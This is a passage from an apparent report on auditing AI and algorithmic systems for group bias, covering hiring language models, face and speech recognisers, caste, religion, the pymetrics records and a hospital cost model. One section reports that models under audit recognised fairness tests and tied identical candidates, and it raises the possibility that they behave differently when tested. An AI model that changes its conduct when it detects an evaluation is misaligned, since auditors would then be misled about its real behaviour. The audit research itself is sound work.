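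Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make a similar point about medical audits. A clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and the output looks the same in all three cases. They tested their own audit on synthetic patients, for whom they knew where the disparities came from. The number of diseases with a significant gap correlated more closely with the gap's size relative to the smallest detectable gap (a rank correlation of 0.78) than with its raw size (0.56). A further check, on whether a gap came from proxies, was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 gaps that came from proxies, without any warning. Because the data were synthetic, these results can't show how common such failures are in hospitals.

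Borderline verdicts can also change with the numerical settings used to run a model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares audits of the same models under different settings. Pass-fail verdicts changed in six of the 17 cases where the margin of error included the pass mark, and in none of the 43 where it did not. One racial comparison in the study was based on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other.

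Choosing test cases carefully can reduce the number an auditor needs. An auditor who sends random cases needs four times as many to halve her margin of error. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers, and prove upper and lower bounds on how many queries she needs. In their upper bound, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of queries. The bounds also depend on how complicated the possible differences between groups are, which an outsider may not know. The auditor must also know which group each case belongs to.

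### When nobody recorded the group

Auditors often don't know the race of the people whose decisions they are checking. American lenders are generally not allowed to collect race on applications for credit cards or car loans, and published audits of hiring software have missing race data too. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) considers an auditor with two sets of records. One contains decisions and proxies for race, such as surnames and postcodes. The other, perhaps a census, contains the same proxies and people's race. No key links the individuals in the two sets.

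Suppose a bank approved 70 of the 100 loan applicants in a district, and the census implies that 20 of the 100 belong to a minority. If the bank refused all 20, it approved 87.5 percent of the majority applicants. If it approved all 20, it approved 62.5 percent of the majority applicants. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anywhere from 87.5 percentage points in the majority's favour to 37.5 points in the minority's. The range would be just as wide with a hundred million applicants in the same proportions.

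A better proxy narrows it. Suppose the same 100 people live in two districts:

| District | Applicants | From the minority | Approved | Possible minority approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 18 | 8 | 6 to 8 |
| South | 80 | 2 | 62 | 0 to 2 |
| Both | 100 | 20 | 70 | 6 to 10 |

In the north, at most two approvals went to majority applicants, so at least six went to the minority. Overall, the bank approved between 30 and 50 percent of the minority and between 75 and 80 percent of the majority. The gap is therefore between 25 and 50 percentage points, so the auditor can be sure it favours the majority without knowing anyone's race. Kallus and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the range shrinks to a single value only if the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome.

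They tested this on 14,903 American mortgage applications with recorded race by setting the race labels aside. Using county and income as proxies gave wide ranges for the gap, all of which contained the true value, but none ruled out a gap of zero. A second test examined a program that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using genetic variants that correlate strongly with race as proxies. These showed that the program made correct high-dose recommendations less often for Asian patients than for others, but the direction of the gap between white and Black patients remained unclear.

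Auditors who use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding usually report one number, which they can get by assuming that race is unrelated to the outcome among people who share a surname and an address. In the single district above, that assumption puts the minority's approval rate at 70 percent, the same as everyone's, and makes the gap zero. The assumption rules out the kind of difference an auditor would want to find. Assigning each person the most probable race is even worse in this example, because it would put all 100 people in the majority and leave no minority to test. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) studies the distortion such hard labels cause, including in an audit of 30,162 income records where the true race is known.

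Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious" when the data allow a range, but a survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), considers inferred groups valuable despite their errors. The two views are compatible if auditors use inferred race to decide where to look and publish the range as the finding. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), lost labels affect which repair an audit recommends as well as the size of the gap it measures. The paper adds that a report without separate figures for each combination of groups can record a fairness gain that the developer achieved by making the model worse for everyone. Raising the majority's error from 4 to 24 percent would close the recogniser's gap.

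### Where real products differ

The departure model assumes that users notice errors, decide independently and are free to leave, so it fits a phone app better than a bank or an employer. Mobley could not stop dealing with Workday's software while he wanted jobs at companies that used it. People in his position stay in the pooled figure, and an employer usually can't calculate the error rate that the model relies on. The feedback also weakens if a developer trains on text or recordings from elsewhere instead of its current users' data.

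The sample-size formula assumes that cases are independent and that the product stays the same. The 43 readmissions in *Same Model, Different People* came from 38 patients, so they were not all independent, and 280 voice commands from ten speakers would be much weaker evidence than 280 from different people. If the developer updates the product every month, cases collected over a year come from a dozen versions. The ranges calculated when attributes are missing also assume that a bank's applicants with a given surname and postcode have the same racial mix as the census reports for such people. Applicants are not a random sample of their neighbours, so the true gap could fall outside the range.

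The figure of 14,000 assumes that the developer doesn't select test users by accent. She could instead recruit 280 speakers with the minority accent and test the recogniser on them directly, and so could an outsider if the product accepts anyone's voice. A group's small size explains why nobody comes across its errors by accident, but it doesn't prevent a developer from looking for them. Recruiting is harder for groups defined by several attributes, and testing recruits can't show how a bank treated the people who actually applied.

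## Tests of AI products from outside

Anyone who can send a photograph, a recording or a written request to an AI product can test how it treats different groups, without access to the vendor's code or records. The tester needs enough inputs for which she knows the person's group and, in some tests, the correct answer.

### Two designs

One design uses a labelled benchmark, a collection of inputs with the correct answer and the person's group recorded for each. To test a speech recogniser, the tester collects recordings from two groups of speakers and has people transcribe them. She then runs the product on the recordings and computes the share of words it gets wrong for each group. The groups don't have to match in other respects. A textbook chapter, *Testing discrimination in practice*, argues that if a language tool works worse on one group's writing, it serves that group worse even if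 a feature of the text such as informality accounts for the errors.

The other design changes one detail and holds everything else constant. According to the same chapter, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered this kind of test in the 1970s to study how minority home buyers and renters were treated. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) applied it to hiring. They answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and names such as Emily and Greg drew 50 percent more callbacks than names such as Lakisha and Jamal. A tester can run the same comparison thousands of times on a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a request. If the model accepts Emily and rejects Lakisha, either the name made the difference or the model's answers vary at random. Sending Emily's résumé twice shows how much they vary.

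The swap comes close to testing for direct discrimination, but it is a poor test for indirect discrimination. A program that marks down graduates of a mostly Black college will pass, because both résumés name the same college. According to the textbook chapter, such studies probably underestimate how much irrelevant characteristics affect real applicants.

### Faces

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Their benchmark contained 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. They classified the skin in each picture using the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology.

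All three programs made more errors on women than on men, by 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points, and more on darker than on lighter faces, by 11.8 to 19.2 points. They did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8 to 34.7 percent.

A pooled figure could easily hide this, because the usual test collections contained few such women. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one widely used benchmark and 86.2 percent of another. If half of the remaining 13.8 percent in the second benchmark are women, a program that misclassifies 34.7 percent of them loses only 2.4 points of overall accuracy (0.069 × 34.7) and could still score above 97 percent.

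The vendors could have run this test themselves, but either they hadn't or they hadn't published the results. Two researchers found the gap with a set of photographs, even though the programs' weights were unreadable.

The programs mistook women for men more often than the reverse. According to the textbook chapter, a vendor can easily correct this without retraining, by adjusting the cutoff for classifying a face as female. The higher error rate on darker faces is harder to fix. The chapter reports that all three companies later worked on the disparities. It also questions why anyone should build such a product, since the most common use appears to be choosing which advertisements to show to passers-by.

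Later researchers looked for the cause of the errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) notes that the first tests had not investigated it, and examines how much hair and other features of a picture influence the result. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites experiments which concluded that skin type by itself had very little effect. If that is right, the errors were caused by something else that varied with skin type and sex in the photographs. The women were still poorly served, but the remedy would be different, because a vendor that merely darkened the faces in its training pictures might not reduce the errors.

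Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from matching a face to a particular person, which is how police forces in Britain use such technology. Error rates for one task therefore can't be used for the other. The same benchmark design can be applied to other kinds of image. The textbook chapter reports a 2017 analysis in which programs trained on two prominent picture collections often labelled bridegrooms from countries such as Pakistan and India as chain mail.

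### Voices and dialects

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) applied the benchmark design to five speech recognition systems, using thousands of samples that averaged 15 seconds. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20 percent of samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2 percent of samples from white speakers.

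At those rates, a company whose recordings came 90 percent from white speakers and 10 percent from Black speakers would see about 4 percent of samples fail this badly (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8). It would have no reason to suspect that one group's rate was ten times the other's.

Koenecke suspected that the developers had relied heavily on recordings of white Americans. All five systems had the same weakness, which makes this plausible, but confirming it would require the training data. A count of failed samples also doesn't show how people cope with the failures, and speakers' own accounts are better evidence of that.

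Written dialect causes similar problems. The textbook chapter describes a 2016 study of a widely used language identification tool, which classified 13.2 percent of tweets in African American English as not English, compared with 7.6 percent of tweets in English closer to white usage. Programs often identify the language of a text first, so a developer who used this tool to collect English tweets would lose a larger share of the Black writers' tweets and might train the next product on what was left. The chapter also cites a laboratory study in which hate speech detectors treated markers of dialect as signs of toxicity.

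These error rates describe products from 2016 to 2020, so a buyer in 2026 can't tell from them whether the current versions have the same gaps.

### Names on job applications

Language models have changed more visibly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer an applicant a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements and created pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. They gave each model 24,024 pairs.

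Only pairs that get different answers show whether the names matter. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Across all 24,024 pairs, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If the names made no difference, each group would normally be favoured in about 660 to 735 pairs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A comparable field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

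None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The other two had no clear gap.

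Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. They think later training, in which developers adjust a finished model's behaviour, probably reversed the original bias and then moved models towards neutrality. That fits the three OpenAI models they tested, whose gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names to 0.6 in favour of Black names and then to roughly zero. But only one model in the study dates from 2023, so the study provides little evidence about that generation as a whole.

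Other studies of hiring also find advantages for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. In another test it describes, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. The paper adds that the direction of the bias may depend on how the tester frames the task and on gendered wording in the job description.

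A system could favor women and Black applicants on average and still disadvantage Black men, as in the example of a classifier that looks fair by race and by sex. A large 2025 experiment found roughly this pattern, with higher scores for women's names and lower scores for Black men's names when qualifications were comparable.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) suspected that how a tester asks the question might explain some of these disagreements. They gave hiring, lending and medical triage cases to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in groups of four. The applicants' names signalled their race or ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and their sex.

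None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This includes the difference in hiring ratings, which were 0.047 points higher for Black applicants on a five-point scale.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in some of the rankings to check which ones their method could detect. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place for Black applicants. In lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study of charitable aid had reported for one group.

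The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as race. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places, regardless of name. A tester who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

Models may also respond to being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four identical applications under different names, the models always ranked them equal. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 percent of answers, compared with only 2 percent when the applications also differed in quality. The models also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may be a sensible answer to identical applications rather than a way of hiding prejudice during an audit. A tester still learns very little from these ties, and should use applications that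 also differ in quality.

According to Vohra and Ravikiran's summary, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who studied African American English, found that models respond more favourably to a group when a prompt mentions it outright than when the prompt signals it indirectly. Users who write in dialect usually don't state their race. If the finding still holds, a developer who tests only with prompts that mention race will see more favourable responses than those users get.

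### Caste

Caste is a hereditary ranking that still shapes marriage, work and status in South Asia and its diaspora. Brahmins rank highest, while Dalits, whom others historically called "untouchables", are outside and below the traditional order. Indian surnames often indicate caste, so testers can use the same methods they use for race.

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, tried both designs on job interviews. They had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 score transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 British job seekers. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to signal a different caste, sex or region did not significantly change the scores. But with names removed, the Indian transcripts scored lower than the British ones on every measure, including whether the person seemed worth hiring. Differences in vocabulary, sentence length and readability accounted for only part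 of the gap.

A company that ran only the name test would have found no cause for concern. But the comparison between countries also has problems. The Indians were students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while the British participants were native English speakers, half of them 30 or older, so some of the British participants may have given better answers. The transcripts also came from a speech recogniser. If it made more mistakes with Indian accents, part of the gap arose before either model processed the transcripts.

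In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found no significant effect of caste on résumé scores. They tested four models using surnames from groups that the Indian constitution protects and surnames from other groups. Some individual scores still differed sharply. One model gave a surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor, a surname from a protected group, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Another favoured the surname from a protected group, giving a lawyer 78 as Sneha Yadav and 55 as Sneha Jha. Because the researchers picked out these pairs after seeing the results, the pairs are weak evidence about caste, but better evidence that an irrelevant change can move a score by 20 points or more. That should concern employers who rely on these scores.

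*Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) reports five studies covering a wide range of Indian occupations. Among other findings, names from dominant castes were shortlisted at higher rates.

The clearest caste patterns come from tests that require the model to supply or imagine a person. In the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), Grok, Gemini and Claude completed sentences such as "the most intelligent engineer in the office is". None chose a Dalit surname. For manual scavenging, the illegal practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok supplied a surname linked to communities that had been forced into that work. When asked to polish a professional biography, Gemini deleted the word "Dalit", which the person in the example had chosen to include. Claude deleted it in one biography and kept it in another.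 The article doesn't give the number of prompts, so these examples can't show how often this happens. MIT Technology Review reported similar patterns in GPT-5 and in OpenAI's video generator Sora, according to an extract in The Living Library.

Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, ran a larger and more careful test on marriage. They took 200 real profiles from an Indian matchmaking site and made 25 versions of each, one for every combination of five castes and five income levels. Five models then rated the profiles from the viewpoint of a prospective bride or groom of a stated caste. When GPT-5-nano rated women from the viewpoint of a Brahmin man, its estimated score for social acceptance was 3.3 points lower, on a ten-point scale, for a Dalit than for a Brahmin. Moving from the highest income to the lowest lowered the score by only about 0.3 points. BharatGPT, a model built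 for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings, while Qwen's ratings varied little by caste.

The wording of the prompt limits what can be concluded from the scores. It described someone "open to love" from "a traditional family" and asked how socially acceptable the match would be. In a 2012 survey, only about 5 percent of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a low score might accurately predict how relatives would react. Such a score would still do harm if a matchmaking site used it to decide whose profile to show.

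The caste results therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a model can reproduce a stereotype when it invents an engineer but mostly ignore the surname when it judges a full résumé. Zaveri and Shah's shortlisting result is a reason not to rely on models ignoring surnames.

### Religion

*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), the best-known test on religion, found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, persistently associated Muslims with violence. A later study, described in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), examined models that developers had trained to avoid openly biased answers. Some of the bias returned when prompts contained common Muslim names and didn't mention religion, just as tests using African American English revealed bias that explicit labels did not.

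*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) reports a test in which models wrote debates between followers of different religions. The Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian. In another test, models from the Llama and Mistral families stereotyped Eastern religions and refused far more requests about Judaism or Islam. Refusing such requests avoids an insult but leaves Muslim and Jewish users without an answer.

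*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) points out that nearly all this work looks for offensive output. It tests instead whether models leave out religion when people ask about ordinary ethical decisions, for which many believers would turn to their faith. Such an omission is especially hard for users to notice because nothing in the answer is wrong.

### From a difference in outputs to its cause and effects

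A well-run outside test shows that one version of a product, given particular inputs, produced different outputs or more errors for one group, but it doesn't show why. Gao and colleagues could only infer that later training had reversed the hiring gap, and Koenecke could only suspect that the training recordings were the cause. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't settle the question, because the explanation may have nothing to do with how the model produced the answer.

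The number of people affected depends on facts that only the vendor or its customers have, such as whether employers used the model this way and for how many applications. If employers had run 50,000 applications from Black candidates through GPT-3.5-turbo with Gao and colleagues' instructions, a gap of 2.1 percentage points would have meant about 1,050 fewer interviews. All the hiring studies here tested general-purpose models with instructions the researchers wrote. An employer's product adds its own instructions, its own program for reading CVs and perhaps a human reviewer, and each could widen a gap or remove it.

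Results can also become outdated quickly. The finding for GPT-3.5-turbo did not hold for its successor a year later, and even the direction of the bias was different.

Vendors can distort a test by changing a product without announcing it. Suppose a tester plays all her recordings of men in March and all her recordings of women in April, and an update in between cuts everyone's error rate from 10 to 7 percent. She will find a three-point gap between the sexes that never existed. She can avoid this by alternating the groups, or by using a fixed, dated version of the model, as Naik and colleagues did with GPT-5-nano. Consumer apps often don't offer dated versions. Vohra and Ravikiran also faced random variation from two services, even though they had set their models to give the most consistent answers possible.

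Terms of service are another obstacle. They may forbid automated requests, invented accounts or the publication of comparisons, and a vendor can close the account of anyone who breaks them. A general-purpose model is usually easy to test through a paid developer account, but testing a bank's loan program could mean submitting hundreds of false applications, which may be illegal as well as against the terms. This probably helps explain why there is plenty of evidence about chatbots and little about the systems that decide about loans and jobs.

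### Which groups get tested

An outside test covers only the groups the tester chose. Gao and colleagues compared Black and white names, and Vohra and Ravikiran added Hispanic and Asian ones, but neither study included religion. The programs tested in *Gender Shades* recognised only two sexes, so the textbook chapter suggests counting their error rate for nonbinary people as 100 percent.

Research on AI bias gives less attention to religion than to race, and much less than to gender. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from four major conferences and publishers over ten years. Of these, 151 studied gender, 57 race or ethnicity, and 36 religion, with some papers covering several. The review used keyword searches and took only the first 250 results from two of the four sources, so the exact shares are uncertain,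 but the gap between gender and religion is too wide for that to matter much.

Ghosh and Wilson blame a Western view of identity in the research field. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues likewise say that tests have concentrated on identities that matter in the Global North, such as race and gender. They examine caste and religion in GPT-4 Turbo instead.

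There are probably practical reasons too. American researchers can use previously checked lists of names that signal race and sex, and compare their results with decades of experiments on employers. A face or voice seldom reveals a person's religion, and a surname is often an unreliable guide to it. Someone testing speech recognition only has to count the wrong words, but many requests about faith have no correct answer to score against. If a model describes conversion to one religion more warmly than conversion to another, the tester must first decide whether the two descriptions ought to be the same.

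## Studies of real decisions using internal records

Testing a hiring program with invented applicants doesn't show how many real applicants it turned away, or which groups they belonged to. Vendors and employers have that information in their records, but outsiders rarely see it. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4.2 million applications, which about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

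### One vendor, 4.2 million applications

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 employees already in the role from that of random people in its database. A high score therefore means roughly that an applicant plays like the current staff. The models recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, which was 58 percent of applicants for the average position. Bommasani and colleagues count the rest as rejections, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and a manager was unlikely to read them all. But they don't know what each employer did with the recommendations.

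The company tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers, in a study the company funded, inspected seven of the models and found that it had trained them under a constraint against adverse impact. The company's researchers later published pooled selection rates that gave no cause for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3).

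The results looked much worse when each position was tested separately. A position counted as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
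| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions. If the models had recommended these applications at the same rate as the most selected group's, another 11,513 would have been recommended. The gap in recommendation rates averaged 29 percentage points in those positions, compared with 5.8 points between Black and white applicants in the pooled figures.

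With 772 tests, some gaps will arise by chance. Before any correction for this, 136 positions met both conditions for Black applicants. After a standard correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of flagged positions, 82 remained. Each test compares a group with whichever group did best, which makes chance gaps slightly more likely than the correction assumes. But the same procedure flagged only four positions for white applicants, so chance can't explain much of the difference.

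### How two jobs can cancel out

A pooled figure can hide gaps like these in two ways. In the simplest case, the gaps run in opposite directions:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (Black) |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (white) |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both jobs call for scrutiny, but the pooled figures show perfect equality.

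Pooling can also hide a gap in one job by diluting it with results from a job that has no gap. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from each group are recommended for job B. The pooled rates are then 50 percent for Black applicants and 60 percent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.83, which is above the threshold despite the gap in job A. Dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancellation does, since so few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

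Pooling jobs can also produce a gap that exists in no single job. If job A accepts 80 percent of both Black and white applicants, job B accepts 20 percent of both, and most Black applicants apply for job B while most white applicants apply for job A, the pooled acceptance rates will differ widely. An auditor who publishes only a pooled ratio can therefore overstate or understate the gaps within jobs.

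Grouping positions by occupation did little to reveal adverse impact in individual positions. For computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just over the 0.8 threshold, although eight of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. The occupational ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines, employers calculate the ratio for each job, but the official worked example for New York City's hiring-audit law appears to combine positions and even employers.

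Testing by sex alone would also have missed much of the adverse impact, since only 17 positions showed it against women. When Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, they found adverse impact against Black women in 56 positions, which received 44 percent of Black women's applications. The results for Black men were similar, at 71 positions and 35 percent of applications, so the gap in these records is mainly one of race.

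The games don't reveal an applicant's race the way a name or postcode might. Scores must still have differed by group, and a constraint during training evidently didn't prevent this among later applicants. The difference may have come from the training examples. If an employer's 50 chosen employees came mostly from one group and played in a characteristic way, the model would reward that way of playing. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

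### Missing race data

About 60 percent of applicants have no race on record. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and applicants could decline to answer. The researchers did not guess the missing entries, and had no names to base guesses on. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. This left 974 of the 1,746 positions untested for Black applicants, so the 10.6 percent figure describes fewer than half of the positions.

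Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total harm. They are very likely right about the number of people affected, because some of those who didn't report their race were surely Black or Asian applicants to the flagged positions. It's less clear that the percentages are too low. Employers that collected race data may differ from those that didn't, perhaps by being more careful about discrimination, and nobody knows whether small positions have larger or smaller gaps than big ones.

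The result also has limited legal meaning. Only 16 percent of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. For many of these positions, the four-fifths rule is therefore only a convenient benchmark. Even where American law applies, adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke it. The records don't include job performance, so they can't show whether the games were a justified test. Nor could the researchers tell whether pymetrics had an equally effective but less discriminatory model available.

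The percentages are not a reliable guide to other products, because the models scored games. They provide little evidence of how common adverse impact is in newer tools that use language models to read CVs. The arithmetic of pooling, however, is the same for any vendor with many clients.

### Terms of access

The study took place because pymetrics agreed to it. Under the contract, which the researchers published with their paper, the company had 30 days to read a manuscript before publication and could demand removal of confidential business information, but it could not edit or block the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start repairs at once and have them mentioned in the publication. These are good terms for a study of this kind, because a company that can veto results will tend to release only the flattering ones.

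The contract gave the university access until the end of 2025, required it to delete the data within 24 hours of the term ending, and forbade it from sharing the data without permission. Other researchers therefore can't rerun the analysis unless pymetrics, or the company that acquired it in August 2022, lets them. The researchers also discussed data cleaning with pymetrics staff. This was probably unavoidable, because only the staff knew which entries were test models or coding errors, but it means the independent analysis relied partly on the company's help.

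Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access. Their worry seems justified, because pymetrics allowed an independent study and now has a published record of adverse impact, which a competitor that kept its records closed does not have.

### Rejected everywhere

Records from many employers can also show whether the same people fail repeatedly, which one employer's files can't. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendations, compared with 4 percent of those who applied for ten.

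As a rough comparison, if every position turned down 41.8 percent of applicants, the average in these records, and each decision was independent, about 3 percent of people who applied four times would be rejected every time (0.418<sup>4</sup>), as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied ten times. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied for, and the observed share was higher than that baseline for every number of applications. The ten-application figure is based on few people, since only 522 applicants applied exactly ten times and 4 percent of them is about 21.

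Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, so a person who failed at one of these companies would automatically fail at another that used the same model. More often, the models differed but drew on the same games. Applicants could play these games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications for nearly a year.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the field experiment with which Gao and colleagues compared their language models. In that experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person, then counted how often that person got no reply from any company. Among people with four applications, 28.9 percent got no reply,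 compared with 33.3 percent expected if the companies had decided independently. Across all numbers of applications, the results fitted the assumption of independent decisions well.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the repeated rejections may be a distinctive feature of screening by one vendor. Their comparison with the study by Kline and colleagues is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants in that study were designed to be about equally attractive, so none was consistently weak. Real applicants differ, and someone with little experience might be rejected by ten employers deciding independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection. It doesn't affect their finding of adverse impact, which depends only on who passed the screening.

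The experiment also found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions. This figure and the 10.6 percent for pymetrics measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether the games are worse than recruiters. Kline and his colleagues changed the name and kept the qualifications comparable, whereas the pymetrics figure comes from real applicants, who may have differed in many ways besides race.

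A program's records have an advantage over any experiment on recruiters because the program can decide the same cases again. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for, and got results for 939 people. Every one of them was recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only for jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had really chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The four researchers who made the detector argument had this kind of investigation in mind, and it was possible because the company cooperated.

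### A hospital program that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial program that American health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Choosing patients this way assumes that those with the greatest needs will benefit most, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. Using health records, the study found a serious problem that the program's scores alone would not have revealed.

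The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

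A hypothetical example shows why the fault was hard to see. A white woman with three chronic illnesses and a Black woman with five each cost $9,000 a year to treat, because the Black woman sees specialists less often. A program that predicts $9,000 for both is correct. If the vendor compares predictions with bills separately for each race, it will find no error in either group. Testing the program on two made-up patients who differ only in race might also reveal nothing, since their bills would be identical.

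Detecting the gap requires comparing the scores with a measure of illness, using the score, race and medical results for each patient. A vendor with only billing records can't make that comparison, and neither can a patient, who may not know that a score exists.

Understanding the program's weights would have helped less than knowing what it predicted. Anyone who knew that the target was cost, and that Black patients received less care, could have suspected the problem without any data. Mullainathan, who worked on this study, and his three co-authors emphasize in the detector argument that the builders of an algorithm have to specify what it should predict. Here that choice caused the harm, and people could change it. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

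According to the same article, the researchers cautioned that their results come from one program at one academic medical centre. They described the program as typical of an approach used across the industry and affecting millions of patients, so similar errors elsewhere are plausible. But the increase from 17.7 to 46.5 percent applies to that centre in those years and should not be used as an estimate for hospital software in 2026.

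### Separating justified from unjustified gaps

Someone defending the decisions in either study could still argue that a group's members get different results because they differ in something that ought to matter. Jung and colleagues offer a way to test this if the records include outcomes. They illustrate it with human decisions, using 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011.

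Police officers may frisk people they stop, patting down their outer clothing, if they believe those people are carrying a weapon. Officers frisked white pedestrians in 44 percent of stops, Black pedestrians in 57 percent and Hispanic pedestrians in 58 percent. The raw gap of 13 to 14 points could be justified if the Black and Hispanic people stopped were more likely to be armed.

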